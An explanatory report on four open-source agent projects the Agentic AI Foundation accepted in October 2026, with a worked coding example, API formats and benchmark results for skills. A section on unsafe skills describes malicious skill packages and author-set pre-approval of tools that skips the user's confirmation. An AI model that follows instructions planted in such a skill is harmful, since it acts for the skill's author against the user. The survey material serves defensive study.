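# The Agentic AI Foundation's four new projects of October 2026: Agent Skills, Open Responses, OpenEnv and OpenSandbox

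## The October 2026 announcement and the terms behind it

On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a body within the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source projects for AI agents, announced that it had accepted four more. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools and read the results, until it finishes a task. Anthropic contributed Agent Skills, OpenAI Open Responses, Hugging Face OpenEnv, and Alibaba OpenSandbox. The foundation made the announcement on the first day of AGNTCon + MCPCon North America, a two-day conference in San Jose, California. In its press release, *Agentic AI Foundation Announces Four New Projects* (2026), it counts ten projects, up from three at its launch ten months earlier.

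All four projects existed before the October 2026 announcement. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the company launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. The software index ecosyste.ms dates Alibaba's OpenSandbox repository to 17 December 2025, and the Open Responses changelog dates that project's launch to 15 January 2026. Jimmy Song's software directory, in its entry on *OpenEnv*, lists Meta's PyTorch team as the author and October 2025 as the release date. Hugging Face now hosts the OpenEnv code. According to its documentation, *OpenEnv*, a committee from eleven organisations, including Meta's PyTorch team, directs the project.

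A contribution transfers an existing project from its owner to the foundation. Anthropic, for example, handed over the Agent Skills name and logo, the web domain, and the GitHub account that holds the project's files. The software stayed the same. *AAIF에 Agent Skills, Open Responses, OpenEnv, OpenSandbox 합류해 프로젝트 10개로* (2026), from the Korean PyTorch community PyTorchKR, observes that the announcement mentions no change in how anyone uses the four projects and that only their governance changes. Vaughan-Nichols, reporting from the conference in *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (2026), wrote that the foundation's chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, gave control as the reason: "A protocol owned by one vendor is private property."

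The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software such as Linux and Kubernetes, announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 in *Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The new foundation started with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, an open-source agent. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a text file in which a software project leaves guidance for coding agents. Agent2Agent, agentgateway and Agent Router joined during 2026. On launch day Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, wrote that he most wanted the foundation to produce a community-run specification of OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, or something close to it, because dozens of slightly incompatible imitations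 already existed. Ten days later, in *Agent Skills* (2025), he guessed that Anthropic's skills might end up at the foundation too. The October additions roughly match his wish and his guess, though Open Responses builds on a different OpenAI interface, the Responses API.

### One failing test

An example makes the vocabulary around these projects easier to follow. Suppose a programmer at an online shop has changed the code that calculates discounts, and an automated test now fails. A 10 per cent discount on a 50-euro order should leave 45 euros, but the program returns 40. She opens a coding agent and types "fix the failing test".

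The model is the part of the agent that produces text. It is a neural network whose internal numbers, or weights, its developer has set by training. It takes in and puts out text in units called tokens, which are often a short word or part of one. A model by itself can only produce text, so it cannot open the shop's files or run the test. The harness does those things. It is the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages the model's input. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are harnesses.

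The harness may run on the programmer's laptop while the model runs in its provider's data centre, so the two need an agreed way to exchange messages. An application programming interface (API) sets the form in which one program sends requests to another and gets answers. The harness's first request contains the programmer's instruction and a list of available tools for reading files, editing files and running commands.

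The model probably responds first with a tool call, which is structured output containing the name of a tool and the details it needs, in this case "run a command" and the command that starts the test. The harness runs the command and sends the error message to the model in a second request. The model then outputs calls to read the discount file, edit one line, and run the test again, one at a time. This cycle is the agent loop. In the version described in Open Responses' *Specification*, the loop ends when the model's output contains no further tool call, and the user gets the result. Some tool calls never reach the harness, because the provider runs the tool on its own machines and sends the result straight back to the model. OpenAI's file search works this way.

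Each round adds text to the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. The window has to hold the instruction, the list of tools, the error messages, the contents of the files and the model's own earlier output. A test suite that prints thousands of lines of errors can fill a good part of it. Under Open Responses, a developer can choose whether the server drops older material when the text no longer fits or the request fails with an error.

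A customer's complaint about the wrong price might be in the shop's issue tracker, which is a separate system. The harness can reach it through MCP. Someone writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers the issue tracker's functions in the standard form, and any harness that supports MCP can then connect to it. More than 10,000 MCP servers were public by December 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's launch release.

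Running the test means executing code, and the agent may first have to install packages that nobody at the shop has read. *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026), the foundation's blog post on OpenSandbox, describes almost the same job, in which an agent copies a repository, installs what it needs, edits files and runs tests. On the programmer's own machine, those operations could give the agent access to files and services unrelated to the task. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated place to run code so that it cannot freely affect the machine or network around it. Many sandboxes are containers, which are packaged programs that have their own files and processes but share the operating-system kernel (the core that controls the hardware) with the machine they run on. A container starts quickly because it shares the kernel, but for the same reason it isolates code less completely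 than a separate machine would.

A model can learn to run a failing test before it edits the code through reinforcement learning (RL), months before the programmer uses it. In RL, the model tries tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the model's weights towards what scored well. A training task might look much like the programmer's, with a broken repository, a terminal, and a score that depends on whether the test passes at the end. The environment is the program that the agent acts on and gets observations from. It may be a terminal for a coding task, or a browser or a game for other tasks.

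### Where the four projects sit

Agent Skills is a way to give an agent instructions. The shop may have its own rules, such as that discounts round down to the cent and that nobody may alter a test just to make it pass. A colleague writes these into a skill, and the harness loads the instructions into the context window when a task calls for them. Vaughan-Nichols points out that a skill provides guidance without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights and so requires a training run, whereas the shop can write a skill in an afternoon and use it with a model it can't alter.

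Open Responses is a common format for the messages that the harness and the model exchange. It exists because providers' APIs cover much the same things, such as messages and tool calls, but encode them differently. If the shop wants to try another provider's model, someone normally has to rewrite the part of the harness that builds requests and reads replies. Most of that work is unnecessary when both providers accept requests in the Open Responses format.

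OpenEnv covers the environment where the model's developer trained it to do such jobs or tested it on them, which the programmer never sees. OpenSandbox covers the sandbox where the agent's commands run during the job. The harness requests a sandbox, runs the test command in it, reads the output and then has the sandbox deleted.

The foundation's press release calls these "four layers of the agentic stack". The metaphor is a little loose, because each layer of a software stack normally depends on the one below it, and these four projects do not depend on one another in that way. The shop could use skills without the other three, and a training environment is used while the model is being trained, before the programmer works with it.

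### Format, specification, framework, platform

*Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026), published by the technology news site SiliconANGLE on the day of the announcement, gives a mostly clear account of it and explains well why different APIs make it hard to switch providers. The word "tools" in the headline is less apt. In this field, a tool is something an agent calls, like the command runner in the example, and none of the four projects is a tool in that sense. Not all of them are software that a person could download and run, either.

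Agent Skills is a file format, a set of rules for laying out files. According to its overview, a skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions. Open Responses is a specification, a document that defines how conforming software must behave. OpenEnv is a framework, code that other people use to build their own programs, in this case RL environments. It includes a public hub for sharing them. OpenSandbox is a platform, with a server that somebody must keep running and client libraries in several programming languages for sending requests to it.

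| Project | Kind of thing | What adopting it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Skills | File format | Writing a folder in the agreed layout, or building a harness that can read one |
| Open Responses | Specification | Building a model service, or a program that calls one, to the written rules |
| OpenEnv | Framework with a public hub | Installing a library and building an environment on it, or taking a ready-made one from the hub |
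| OpenSandbox | Running platform | Operating a server that creates and deletes sandboxes, and connecting agents to it |

The labels describe what is central to each project, but they overlap. The Agent Skills format has a specification document. Hugging Face published a draft OpenEnv specification for comment alongside the code, as it announced in *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*. OpenSandbox defines its two main APIs in writing so that others can build different servers that implement them.

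Still, the difference matters in practice, because adopting a format requires no code from its owner. Anthropic says that within weeks of the launch of skills in October 2025, outside developers had written loaders (small programs that read skill folders) for Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, none of them Anthropic products. More than 70 agent platforms now support the format, each with its own code. A skill folder would keep working in those products even if everyone stopped maintaining the standard. But nobody can fix all those implementations at once. If the rules leave something open, two harnesses may treat the same folder differently, and Willison found the Agent Skills specification tiny and "quite heavily under-specified" when he read it in December 2025.

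An organization that installs OpenSandbox, by contrast, depends on particular code, including its bugs and release schedule. Any fix or mistake the maintainers make reaches everyone who updates. Users of a framework such as OpenEnv have a similar dependence. Hugging Face describes OpenEnv as experimental and warns that its APIs may change, so anyone who builds an environment on it should expect to revise that environment later. Open Responses is closer to a format, since a provider can write all of its own code, but the result can be checked more strictly because the project publishes acceptance tests that providers can run against their APIs.

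### The press coverage

Deutscher's report differs from the foundation's release on a few other points. She writes that a consistent file layout makes skills easier for agents to process and so lowers the risk of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Neither the foundation nor Anthropic made that claim in their announcements, and it is doubtful as stated, because a consistent layout doesn't correct errors in a skill's content, such as a wrong discount rule.

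Chinese coverage had a different emphasis. In *阿里巴巴智能体沙箱进入AAIF体系，成中国首个被收录开源项目*, the business news outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) presented OpenSandbox as the first project led by a Chinese company to enter the foundation, and hoped it would become a worldwide standard as MCP had. That is a forecast about adoption, which entry into the foundation does not guarantee.

The more serious confusion in the SiliconANGLE report is between OpenEnv and OpenSandbox. Deutscher explains that AI labs train models in sandboxes that imitate the systems where the models will later work, then presents both projects as being about sandboxes. The mistake is easy to make because Hugging Face describes OpenEnv as a framework for "isolated execution environments", and the foundation lists RL training among the uses of OpenSandbox. But the foundation distinguishes them on its *Projects* page, where it describes OpenEnv as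 "open environments for training AI agents" and OpenSandbox as a general-purpose platform for AI applications.

OpenEnv gives a training program a standard way to start a practice task, pass in the agent's actions and read back what happened. OpenSandbox creates an isolated place, runs commands in it for any purpose, and then removes it. For the failing test, an OpenEnv environment could present the broken discount code to a model in training thousands of times, from the same starting point each time. OpenSandbox would run the test command once and return the output to the waiting programmer.

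## Agent Skills, a file format for task instructions

Anthropic developed skills while working on Claude Code, which handled general work well but often lacked the step-by-step knowledge needed for particular business tasks. A skill is a folder of files that supplies that knowledge, and a person can write a basic one without programming.

Published accounts of the project's age differ by two months. Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the open standard on 18 December, the date given in *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Deutscher wrote that Anthropic released Agent Skills in December 2025. David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer, said in the Agentic AI Foundation's release that Anthropic had launched an open standard a year earlier, which gives the standard the launch date of skills. Public code repositories fit the October launch date. *SkillsBench*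 (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 October 2025 was the first day with at least 100 new published skills.

OpenAI adopted the standard within weeks of its publication, according to Yuan and colleagues. Anthropic now counts 70-odd platforms that support it, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's code editor VS Code. API Evangelist, a website about API standards, also lists Google's Gemini CLI and Block's agent goose. Products from Anthropic's closest competitors therefore read the same folders as its own. Nobody has an exact count of the skills. Anthropic reports 1 million published and nearly 280 million installed. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million, but they removed duplicates only within each source, so a skill listed on two sites counts twice.

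### Inside the folder

The Agent Skills specification fits on one web page. It requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a short block of named values, called the frontmatter, followed by instructions in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings and lists.

Two of the values are compulsory. The name can have up to 64 characters, all of them lowercase letters, digits or hyphens. It can't start or end with a hyphen or have two in a row, and it must match the name of the folder. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. For the online shop with the discount bug, a valid SKILL.md in a folder called `discount-rules` could look like this:

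```
---
name: discount-rules
description: Rules for calculating and testing shop discounts. Use when changing discount, coupon or price code, or when a price test fails.
---

1. Round every discount down to the cent.
2. Never edit a test to make it pass. Change the code.
3. If the order contains sale items, read references/sales.md first.
4. Before finishing, run scripts/check_rounding.py.
```

The last two instructions point to other files in the folder. The specification suggests three optional subfolders: `scripts` for code that the agent can run, `references` for documents that it can read when needed, and `assets` for templates, images and data. A script suits work that should give the same result every time, such as the rounding check. The harness determines which programming languages scripts can use.

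Four more fields are optional. `license` gives the terms of use, `compatibility` gives any special requirements, such as internet access, `metadata` holds whatever else the author wants to record, and `allowed-tools` holds a list of tools. API Evangelist warns that any further field is one product's extension and does not carry over to others. The instructions after the frontmatter have no prescribed form. The specification recommends steps, examples and common edge cases, but a single paragraph of prose would be just as valid.

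### Loading in three stages

The specification has agents load skills in stages, a method called progressive disclosure, because loading every installed skill in full would soon fill the context window. At startup the harness loads only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens per skill. When a task calls for a skill, the agent loads the whole SKILL.md file. The specification recommends keeping the instructions under 5,000 tokens and the file under 500 lines. Scripts, references and assets stay on disk until the agent needs them.

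If the programmer has installed 50 skills, they take up 50 × 100 = 5,000 tokens at startup. If the task activates one skill with instructions of the maximum recommended length, the total rises to 5,000 + 5,000 = 10,000. Loading all 50 sets of instructions at startup would take up to 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 tokens.

Real skills are usually shorter. Li and colleagues measured about 767,000 published skills and found a median SKILL.md length of roughly 1,200 tokens, which would bring the total for 50 skills down to 60,000. The startup figure, however, can be higher. At about four characters per token, a description that uses all 1,024 characters takes up about 250 tokens, so 50 of them take up nearly 13,000.

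Using fewer tokens does not always save money. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, Xu and Wu (2026) cut the skills for 40 tasks by up to 54 per cent, and the average cost per task stayed the same or rose slightly. On the smaller of their two models, the agent processed between 46,000 and 51,000 tokens per task regardless of the skill's length, and most of those tokens were files and command output. The provider also billed 95 per cent of the input at a reduced rate because it repeated text from earlier requests. Fully loading fifty skills would affect cost more than loading the one or few in this test, but the main benefit of staged loading is probably the space it leaves in the context window.

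Splitting a skill into several files also affects what the agent reads. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJuror*, reorganised the skills for 82 tasks so that they loaded in stages, without changing the knowledge in them. Agents then opened an average of 3.85 different skill files per run, up from 1.18. Success rates changed less clearly, and improved only where the extra files contained something the agent could act on.

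### How the description gets a skill used

Until a skill is active, the model has only the skill's name and description. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,000 SKILL.md files, treats the description as the main mechanism for matching skills to tasks.

The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. Its good example lists three jobs (extracting text and tables, filling in forms, and merging files) and the words in a user's request that should trigger the skill. In the shop example, the equivalent poor description would be "Helps with prices". The programmer's request, "fix the failing test", mentions neither prices nor discounts. But the description above includes failing price tests, so the model has a reason to open the skill as soon as the error message shows a wrong total.

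Agents still fail to load skills that would help them. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 tasks along with skills people had chosen for those tasks. When the instructions told the agent to load all the skills, it solved 55.4 per cent of the tasks. When it could choose, it loaded the full set in only 49 per cent of runs, and success fell to 51.2 per cent. With a few irrelevant skills mixed in, success fell to 43.5 per cent.

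Li and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that finding the skill is usually not the obstacle. They disagree partly because they counted a run as using skills if the agent opened any skill that came with the task, while the 49 per cent refers to runs that loaded every one. Opening the intended skill may also matter less than it seems. When Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, enlarged the choice from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that were the intended ones fell from 29.6 to 3.3 per cent. Task success stayed stable, partly because related skills can also contain useful procedures.

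### Skills, prompts, tools and training

There are several other ways to give an agent knowledge or abilities, and in practice people combine them.

| | What it contains | When it reaches the model | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | General instructions from whoever built or runs the agent | At the start of every session | Ask before deleting files |
| AGENTS.md | Guidance on one software project | Usually when work on the project starts | How to start the test suite |
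| Skill | A procedure for one kind of task | Description at startup, the rest on demand | How to calculate discounts |
| MCP tool | A function that another program carries out | Tool description first, then the result of each call | Fetch a customer's complaint |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on examples, which changes the model's weights | Before use, and never as text in the window | Train on thousands of past repairs |

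Skills and AGENTS.md files are easy to confuse because both are Markdown files that a person writes for an agent. According to API Evangelist, a skill covers a job to be done, while AGENTS.md covers the codebase. Instructions needed for every task in the shop's code belong in AGENTS.md. The discount rules matter only occasionally, so they fit better in a skill, which the agent loads in full only when needed. The shop could also use the same skill in several projects.

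A skill can't fetch a complaint from the issue tracker by itself, but its instructions can direct the agent to fetch it through an MCP tool and specify what to check in the result. Fine-tuning takes up no room in the context window, but Li and colleagues point out that doing it for every field is expensive and makes the model less general.

### Do skills improve results?

Researchers test whether a skill helps by giving an agent the same task with and without it and having a program check the result. Li and colleagues built SkillsBench this way, with 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and office work. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tests two models on 30 of those tasks. For *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first picked 98 public software engineering skills, then generated ten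 tasks from each. The table shows the share of tasks solved, except in the last row, which shows the average share of checks that the agent's work passed.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 87 | 18 combinations of model and harness | 33.9% | 50.5% |
| Xu and Wu | 30 | GPT-5.5 | 31.3% | 67.3% |
| Xu and Wu | 30 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | 26.0% | 50.7% |
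| Liu and colleagues, with chosen skills | 84 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 51.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, with skills the agent found | 84 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 38.4% |
| Han and colleagues | 980 | 4 combinations of model and harness | 76.6% | 76.9% |

All 18 combinations in SkillsBench did better with skills, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, which the models' training probably covers better. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the average success rate, by up to 7.4 points. Agents that wrote and then used their own skills did worse than agents without any, by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three combinations tested.

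Han and colleagues found almost no effect on average. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and the other 92 had no detectable effect. But at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results among 98 skills. Two of the six are still convincing because their effects were large and went the same way in all four combinations. One raised the average score by 17.7 points and the other lowered it by 17.0.

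Much of the gap between the two benchmarks probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. This is reasonable for a test meant to tell good skills from bad ones, but it inflates the average gain. They also paired each task with suitable skills. They checked that no skill contained a task's solution, but Liu and colleagues still consider some of the pairings too close. In one task, the agent has to find the days on which rivers flooded, and the three skills supplied cover where to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds, and how to count the days.

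Liu and colleagues then removed the chosen skills and let agents search a collection of 34,000 general ones. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 3 points higher than it did without skills, but Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored slightly lower than they did without them. An organisation that writes skills for its own recurring tasks is closer to the earlier test with chosen skills, while a user who installs whatever a search turns up is closer to this one.

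Where skills help, they mostly seem to keep the agent to a reliable procedure. Jiang and colleagues classified a sample of runs and attributed 65.7 per cent of the skill cases to this effect, and 4.5 per cent to the skill supplying a missing fact. The most helpful skill in Han and colleagues' test explains how to use Viper, a library for reading a program's settings. Agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill and in 20 without it. Without the skill, they often wrote their own settings reader, which failed the checks.

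The same tendency to follow a set procedure can also make results worse. In one of Han and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to create four files in a specified folder. The skill contained a template for nearly identical files in a different folder, and the agent followed the template. The agent passed all 16 checks without the skill and 2 with it.

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, collected 307 cases of harm by comparing runs of the same task with different skills or none. The agent failed the task in 125 of them. In 86 of those failures, a skill that looked relevant led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or omit it. Obviously irrelevant skills rarely caused failures. In the other 182 cases, the agent succeeded but used far more tokens or time, most often because the skill prescribed unnecessary steps such as repeated checking. The cases illustrate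 how skills cause harm but not how often, because the researchers went looking for failures.

A skill that works well in one product may also do nothing in another. When Kimi K2.6 was tested in both Codex and Claude Code, 40 of the 98 skills in SWE-Skills-Bench helped in one harness and hurt in the other. Many of those differences are small enough to be noise, but they are a reason to test a skill in the harness where it will run. Li and colleagues found that gains also depended on a skill's length, with around 20 points for short and medium-length skills and only 0.7 points for the most exhaustive ones.

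### Formatting and hallucination

These studies do not support Deutscher's statement that consistent organisation lowers the risk of hallucinations, because none of the comparisons above counted false statements. They scored finished work, which can be poor because of hallucinations or for many other reasons.

The closest test is in Xu and Wu's study of shortened skills. They had a model break each skill into short instructions, then gave agents the same instructions either as running text or in labelled sections. Agents solved 37.5 per cent of the tasks with the running text and 29.2 per cent with the labelled sections. With only 40 tasks, the difference could be chance, but the result is no evidence that labelled sections help. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) reports a similar test of numbered lists, bulleted lists, checklists and prose. Layout made no significant difference,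 but changing the model that wrote the skill usually did.

A result from Jiang and colleagues seems to support the claim better. They turned the same earlier runs into either cleaned-up notes or a SKILL.md file, and agents scored about 6 points higher with the SKILL.md. But writing the file also meant condensing the material and dropping failed attempts, so the gain may have little to do with format. In any case, the standard specifies only the frontmatter and the file name, so the instructions in two valid skills can look completely different.

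Models also hallucinate skills. Yuan and colleagues sent 15,000 requests for skill recommendations to 12 models and agents. On average, about 36 per cent of the distinct skill names they returned did not exist in any registry or on GitHub. The rate ranged from 6.5 to 62 per cent, and most of the systems had web search.

### Unsafe skills

A user who installs a skill lets its author's instructions into the context window and may also run the author's code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) surveyed 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found high-severity problems in 5.2 per cent. *SkillProbe* (2026), a later paper on checking skills, cites the survey's broader finding that 26.1 per cent had at least one vulnerability and that skills with scripts were about twice as likely to have one as skills without.

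A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness, which a skill's author can introduce through carelessness or on purpose. Deliberately harmful skills are much rarer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covers 98,380 skills, and the researchers confirmed 157 of them as malicious, or about 1 in 630. Both surveys may understate the problem. In the first, 17 per cent of the skills initially found had disappeared from their repositories, and harmful skills are more likely than others to disappear. The second counts only confirmed cases.

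*MalSkillBench* (2026) collects 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Most came from a few large campaigns and contained kinds of malware already familiar from other software packages, which suggests that existing malware scanners could catch some of them. Because the collection includes only malicious skills, it can't be used to estimate how common they are. ClawHub scans skills only after publication, according to *SkillProbe*.

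The format itself offers little protection. The specification defines the `allowed-tools` field as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", not as a restriction. The skill's author fills in this list, and can therefore let the skill use those tools without the user's confirmation. According to the specification, the field is experimental and support for it varies between products. (Open Responses has a separate setting with almost the same name, `allowed_tools`.) The project also provides a validator, which checks whether the frontmatter is valid and follows the naming rules. The validator does not examine instructions or code, so the shop's skill would pass even if someone added a harmful script to it.

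The format also has no way to confirm who wrote a skill or whether anyone has changed it since. A separate draft convention led by the internet company Cloudflare covers part of this. As specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* explains, a website publishes a list of its skills with a digest for each, a code computed from the file's contents. If the file changes and the list doesn't, the two no longer match. A matching digest doesn't show that the original was safe. The format leaves it to the harness to isolate a skill's scripts, for example by running them in a sandbox from OpenSandbox. Anthropic has proposed that the project's first tasks at the foundation include security guidance for people who write and install skills, numbered versions of the standard, and a formal process for changing it.

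## Open Responses, a common interface to language models

A skill reaches the model as text in a request, and each model provider has its own request format. Open Responses is meant to give developers one common format.

Angie Jones, in *What Open Responses changes for AI developers*, sets one request in Anthropic's format beside the same request in Google's. She is a vice president of the foundation, so she is promoting the project, but the difference is easy to see. Suppose the programmer's harness asks a model why the discount test fails and allows at most 512 tokens for the answer. Anthropic's Messages API takes this:

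```
{
  "model": "MODEL-NAME",
  "max_tokens": 512,
  "messages": [
    { "role": "user", "content": "Why does the discount test fail?" }
  ]
}
```

Google's generateContent API takes the model's name in the web address and the rest like this:

```
{
  "contents": [
    { "role": "user",
      "parts": [{ "text": "Why does the discount test fail?" }] }
  ],
  "generationConfig": { "maxOutputTokens": 512 }
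}
```

A harness that supports both needs separate code for each, which someone has to revise whenever either company changes its API. In the Open Responses format, the request is:

```
{
  "model": "MODEL-NAME",
  "input": "Why does the discount test fail?",
  "max_output_tokens": 512
}
```

To change provider, the programmer now changes the address, the access key and the model's name, all of which can be kept in a settings file. This is the easiest case, with one short prompt and no tools, and most of the specification deals with longer exchanges.

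### Items and events

Open Responses divides a conversation into items. A `message` item holds text from the user, the developer or the model. A `function_call` item holds a tool call, and a `function_call_output` item holds its result. A `reasoning` item holds some form of the reasoning that a model produces before it answers. A harness builds up the record of a task by adding items from one reply to the next request.

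Each item also has a state. It is `in_progress` while the model is writing it, `completed` when the model has finished, and `incomplete` if the model reaches its token limit partway. An incomplete item must be the last one in the response, and the whole response then counts as incomplete too. A harness that checks the state can avoid running a command that was cut off.

A client can wait for the full reply or ask the server to stream it. A streamed text message arrives as a fixed series of events:

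1. `response.output_item.added` opens the item, with no content yet.
2. `response.content_part.added` opens a part inside it for the text.
3. `response.output_text.delta` brings a piece of text, and repeats as often as necessary.
4. `response.output_text.done` brings the whole text.
5. `response.content_part.done` closes the part.
6. `response.output_item.done` closes the item and brings its final version.

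Every event has a sequence number, so a client can detect a missing event. Some events, such as `response.completed` and `response.failed`, concern the response as a whole. The events let a harness show text as it arrives but wait for the closing event before running a tool call.

### Continuing a conversation

Each new request has to give the model the earlier part of the conversation. The client can send all the old items again, or it can send the identifier of the last response in a field called `previous_response_id`. In the second case Open Responses requires the server to load the earlier exchange, and the model works from:

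earlier input + earlier output + new input

Suppose the first request has 2,000 tokens, the model's tool call has 100, and the error message from the test has 900. The harness sends only the 900 new tokens, but the model still processes 2,000 + 100 + 900 = 3,000. The field therefore reduces how much the harness has to send and keep track of, but it doesn't save space in the context window. The server may shorten the older material if its truncation rules allow, as long as it keeps the three parts in order.

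The server can do this only if it has kept the earlier exchange, and some customers don't want a provider to store their data. The April 2026 version partly solves this with a WebSocket, a connection that stays open between requests. The server can keep the latest response in memory for that connection without writing it to disk. The connection lasts 60 minutes at most. If it drops and the provider has stored nothing, the client has to send the whole conversation again, so a well-designed harness keeps its own copy.

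### The sales report and the email

In the specification's example of tool control, a user wants a summary of the latest sales data and a draft of a follow-up email. The request describes two functions to the model, `get_latest_sales_report` and `send_email`, but the `allowed_tools` list in its `tool_choice` field contains only the first. The model may therefore call `get_latest_sales_report` or no tool at all.

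The developer could have left `send_email` out of the tool list, but `allowed_tools` is meant to reduce cost. Providers often cache the opening part of a request, including the tool descriptions, to avoid processing it again, and changing the tool list usually makes the cached copy useless. With `allowed_tools`, the list stays the same for the whole session while the permissions change from one request to the next.

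The model's first output could be this item:

```
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "id": "fc_1",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "get_latest_sales_report",
  "arguments": "{\"region\": \"north\"}",
  "status": "completed"
}
```

`completed` here means that the model has finished writing the call, but no report has been fetched yet. The function requires a region and the user in the example didn't give one, so the model guessed instead of asking.

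The developer's program now reads the name and arguments, gets the report from the company's database, and makes a second request:

```
{
  "model": "MODEL-NAME",
  "previous_response_id": "resp_1",
  "input": [
    { "type": "function_call_output",
      "call_id": "call_1",
      "output": "{\"total_sales\": 48200}" }
  ]
}
```

The `call_id` ties the result to its call, which matters when the model has made several calls at once. The program should probably also repeat the tool list and the restriction (omitted above for brevity), because `allowed_tools` applies per request. The model then writes the summary and the draft email as an ordinary message. If the user likes the draft, the program can add `send_email` to the permitted list in a later request.

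If the model tries to send the email early, the server must reject or suppress the call. `allowed_tools` therefore restricts what the model can do, unlike the `allowed-tools` field of a skill, which only lists tools that need no further approval. Open Responses lets each server choose how to respond to a blocked call. One server may report an error and another may turn the call into a plain reply, so a client has to handle both. The developer's program, which would send the email, can also check permission again before sending it.

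### Tools that the provider runs

In the sales example, the developer runs the tool, so the response ends at the tool call and the developer's code determines what happens next. When the provider runs the tool, as with OpenAI's file search, the response continues after the tool call. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* describes a model that searches documents and summarises what it finds before the developer's program receives anything back.

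This saves the developer work and several trips across the network, but it also removes the developer's chance to refuse the call. Open Responses has every provider-run tool return an item that shows the developer how the model called it, whether the call succeeded and what came back. MCP falls between the two arrangements. The tool runs on a separate server that may belong to neither party, but the provider can contact that server without first handing control to the developer.

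In the current schema (the machine-readable list of fields and permitted values), the Open Responses tool list accepts only functions, and any tool a provider runs itself is an extension. A harness that gives the model its own command runner, as in the discount example, can use that tool with any server that supports functions. A program that relies on one company's built-in search needs a substitute when it switches providers.

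### Moving to another provider

A provider's extra item types must start with the provider's name, as in `openai:web_search_call`. Under Open Responses, a conversation that contains such an item is tied to that provider's implementation, and nobody should assume that another server can use it. Clients should be ready to ignore types they don't know. Ignoring an item that reports timing is harmless, but ignoring one that holds the search results behind the model's last answer would give the next model the answer without the evidence.

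The prefix is supposed to make these cases easy to spot, and the specification also requires it for streaming events. OpenAI's own API doesn't follow this rule. OpenAI's *Streaming events* lists `response.web_search_call.searching` and similar events for file search, image generation, code execution and MCP. None has an `openai:` prefix, so a program that finds extensions by their prefixes would miss them all.

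Reasoning is harder to move between providers, even though `reasoning` is a standard item type. A provider can return raw text, a summary, an encrypted version, any combination of these, or nothing. The client can't read the encrypted version but can send it back later so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Each provider uses its own format for the encrypted version, so after a switch the new model may get only the visible conversation and a summary, if there was one. Raw text doesn't help much either, because the Open Responses schema requires the `content` field of a reasoning item to be empty when a client sends the item back.

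Compaction, added in the April 2026 version, has the same problem in a worse form. A client can ask the server to condense a long conversation to fit the context window, but the server returns the condensed part encrypted, and presumably only the provider that made it can read it. A developer who wants to be able to switch providers should keep the original items.

The best evidence on how Open Responses works in ordinary use comes from Databricks, a data and AI platform that sells access to models through it. Databricks accepts Open Responses requests and translates them for Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the open models it hosts. In *Query a model with the Open Responses API*, Databricks says behaviour is consistent for most requests but lists exceptions, several of which could break a working program.

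Gemini attaches an encrypted value to every function call. When the developer's program returns the result, it has to include the original call with that value intact, or the follow-up request fails. Databricks warns that some agent frameworks lose the value because they rebuild the call from its name, arguments and identifier. The frameworks aren't obviously at fault, because the standard schema for a function call has no field for such a value, and Open Responses recommends that extensions be optional so that clients can safely ignore them. But a client that ignores this extension can't complete any tool calls.

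Other differences cause no error. Temperature, which sets how random a model's output is, runs from 0 to 2 in Open Responses. On Databricks, Claude and Gemini use a scale from 0 to 1, so Databricks halves the number, and a request for 1.0 acts like 0.5. This conversion is sensible, but the standard doesn't prescribe it, and another service could pass the number through unchanged. The same request to the same model would then give more varied answers on that service than on Databricks.

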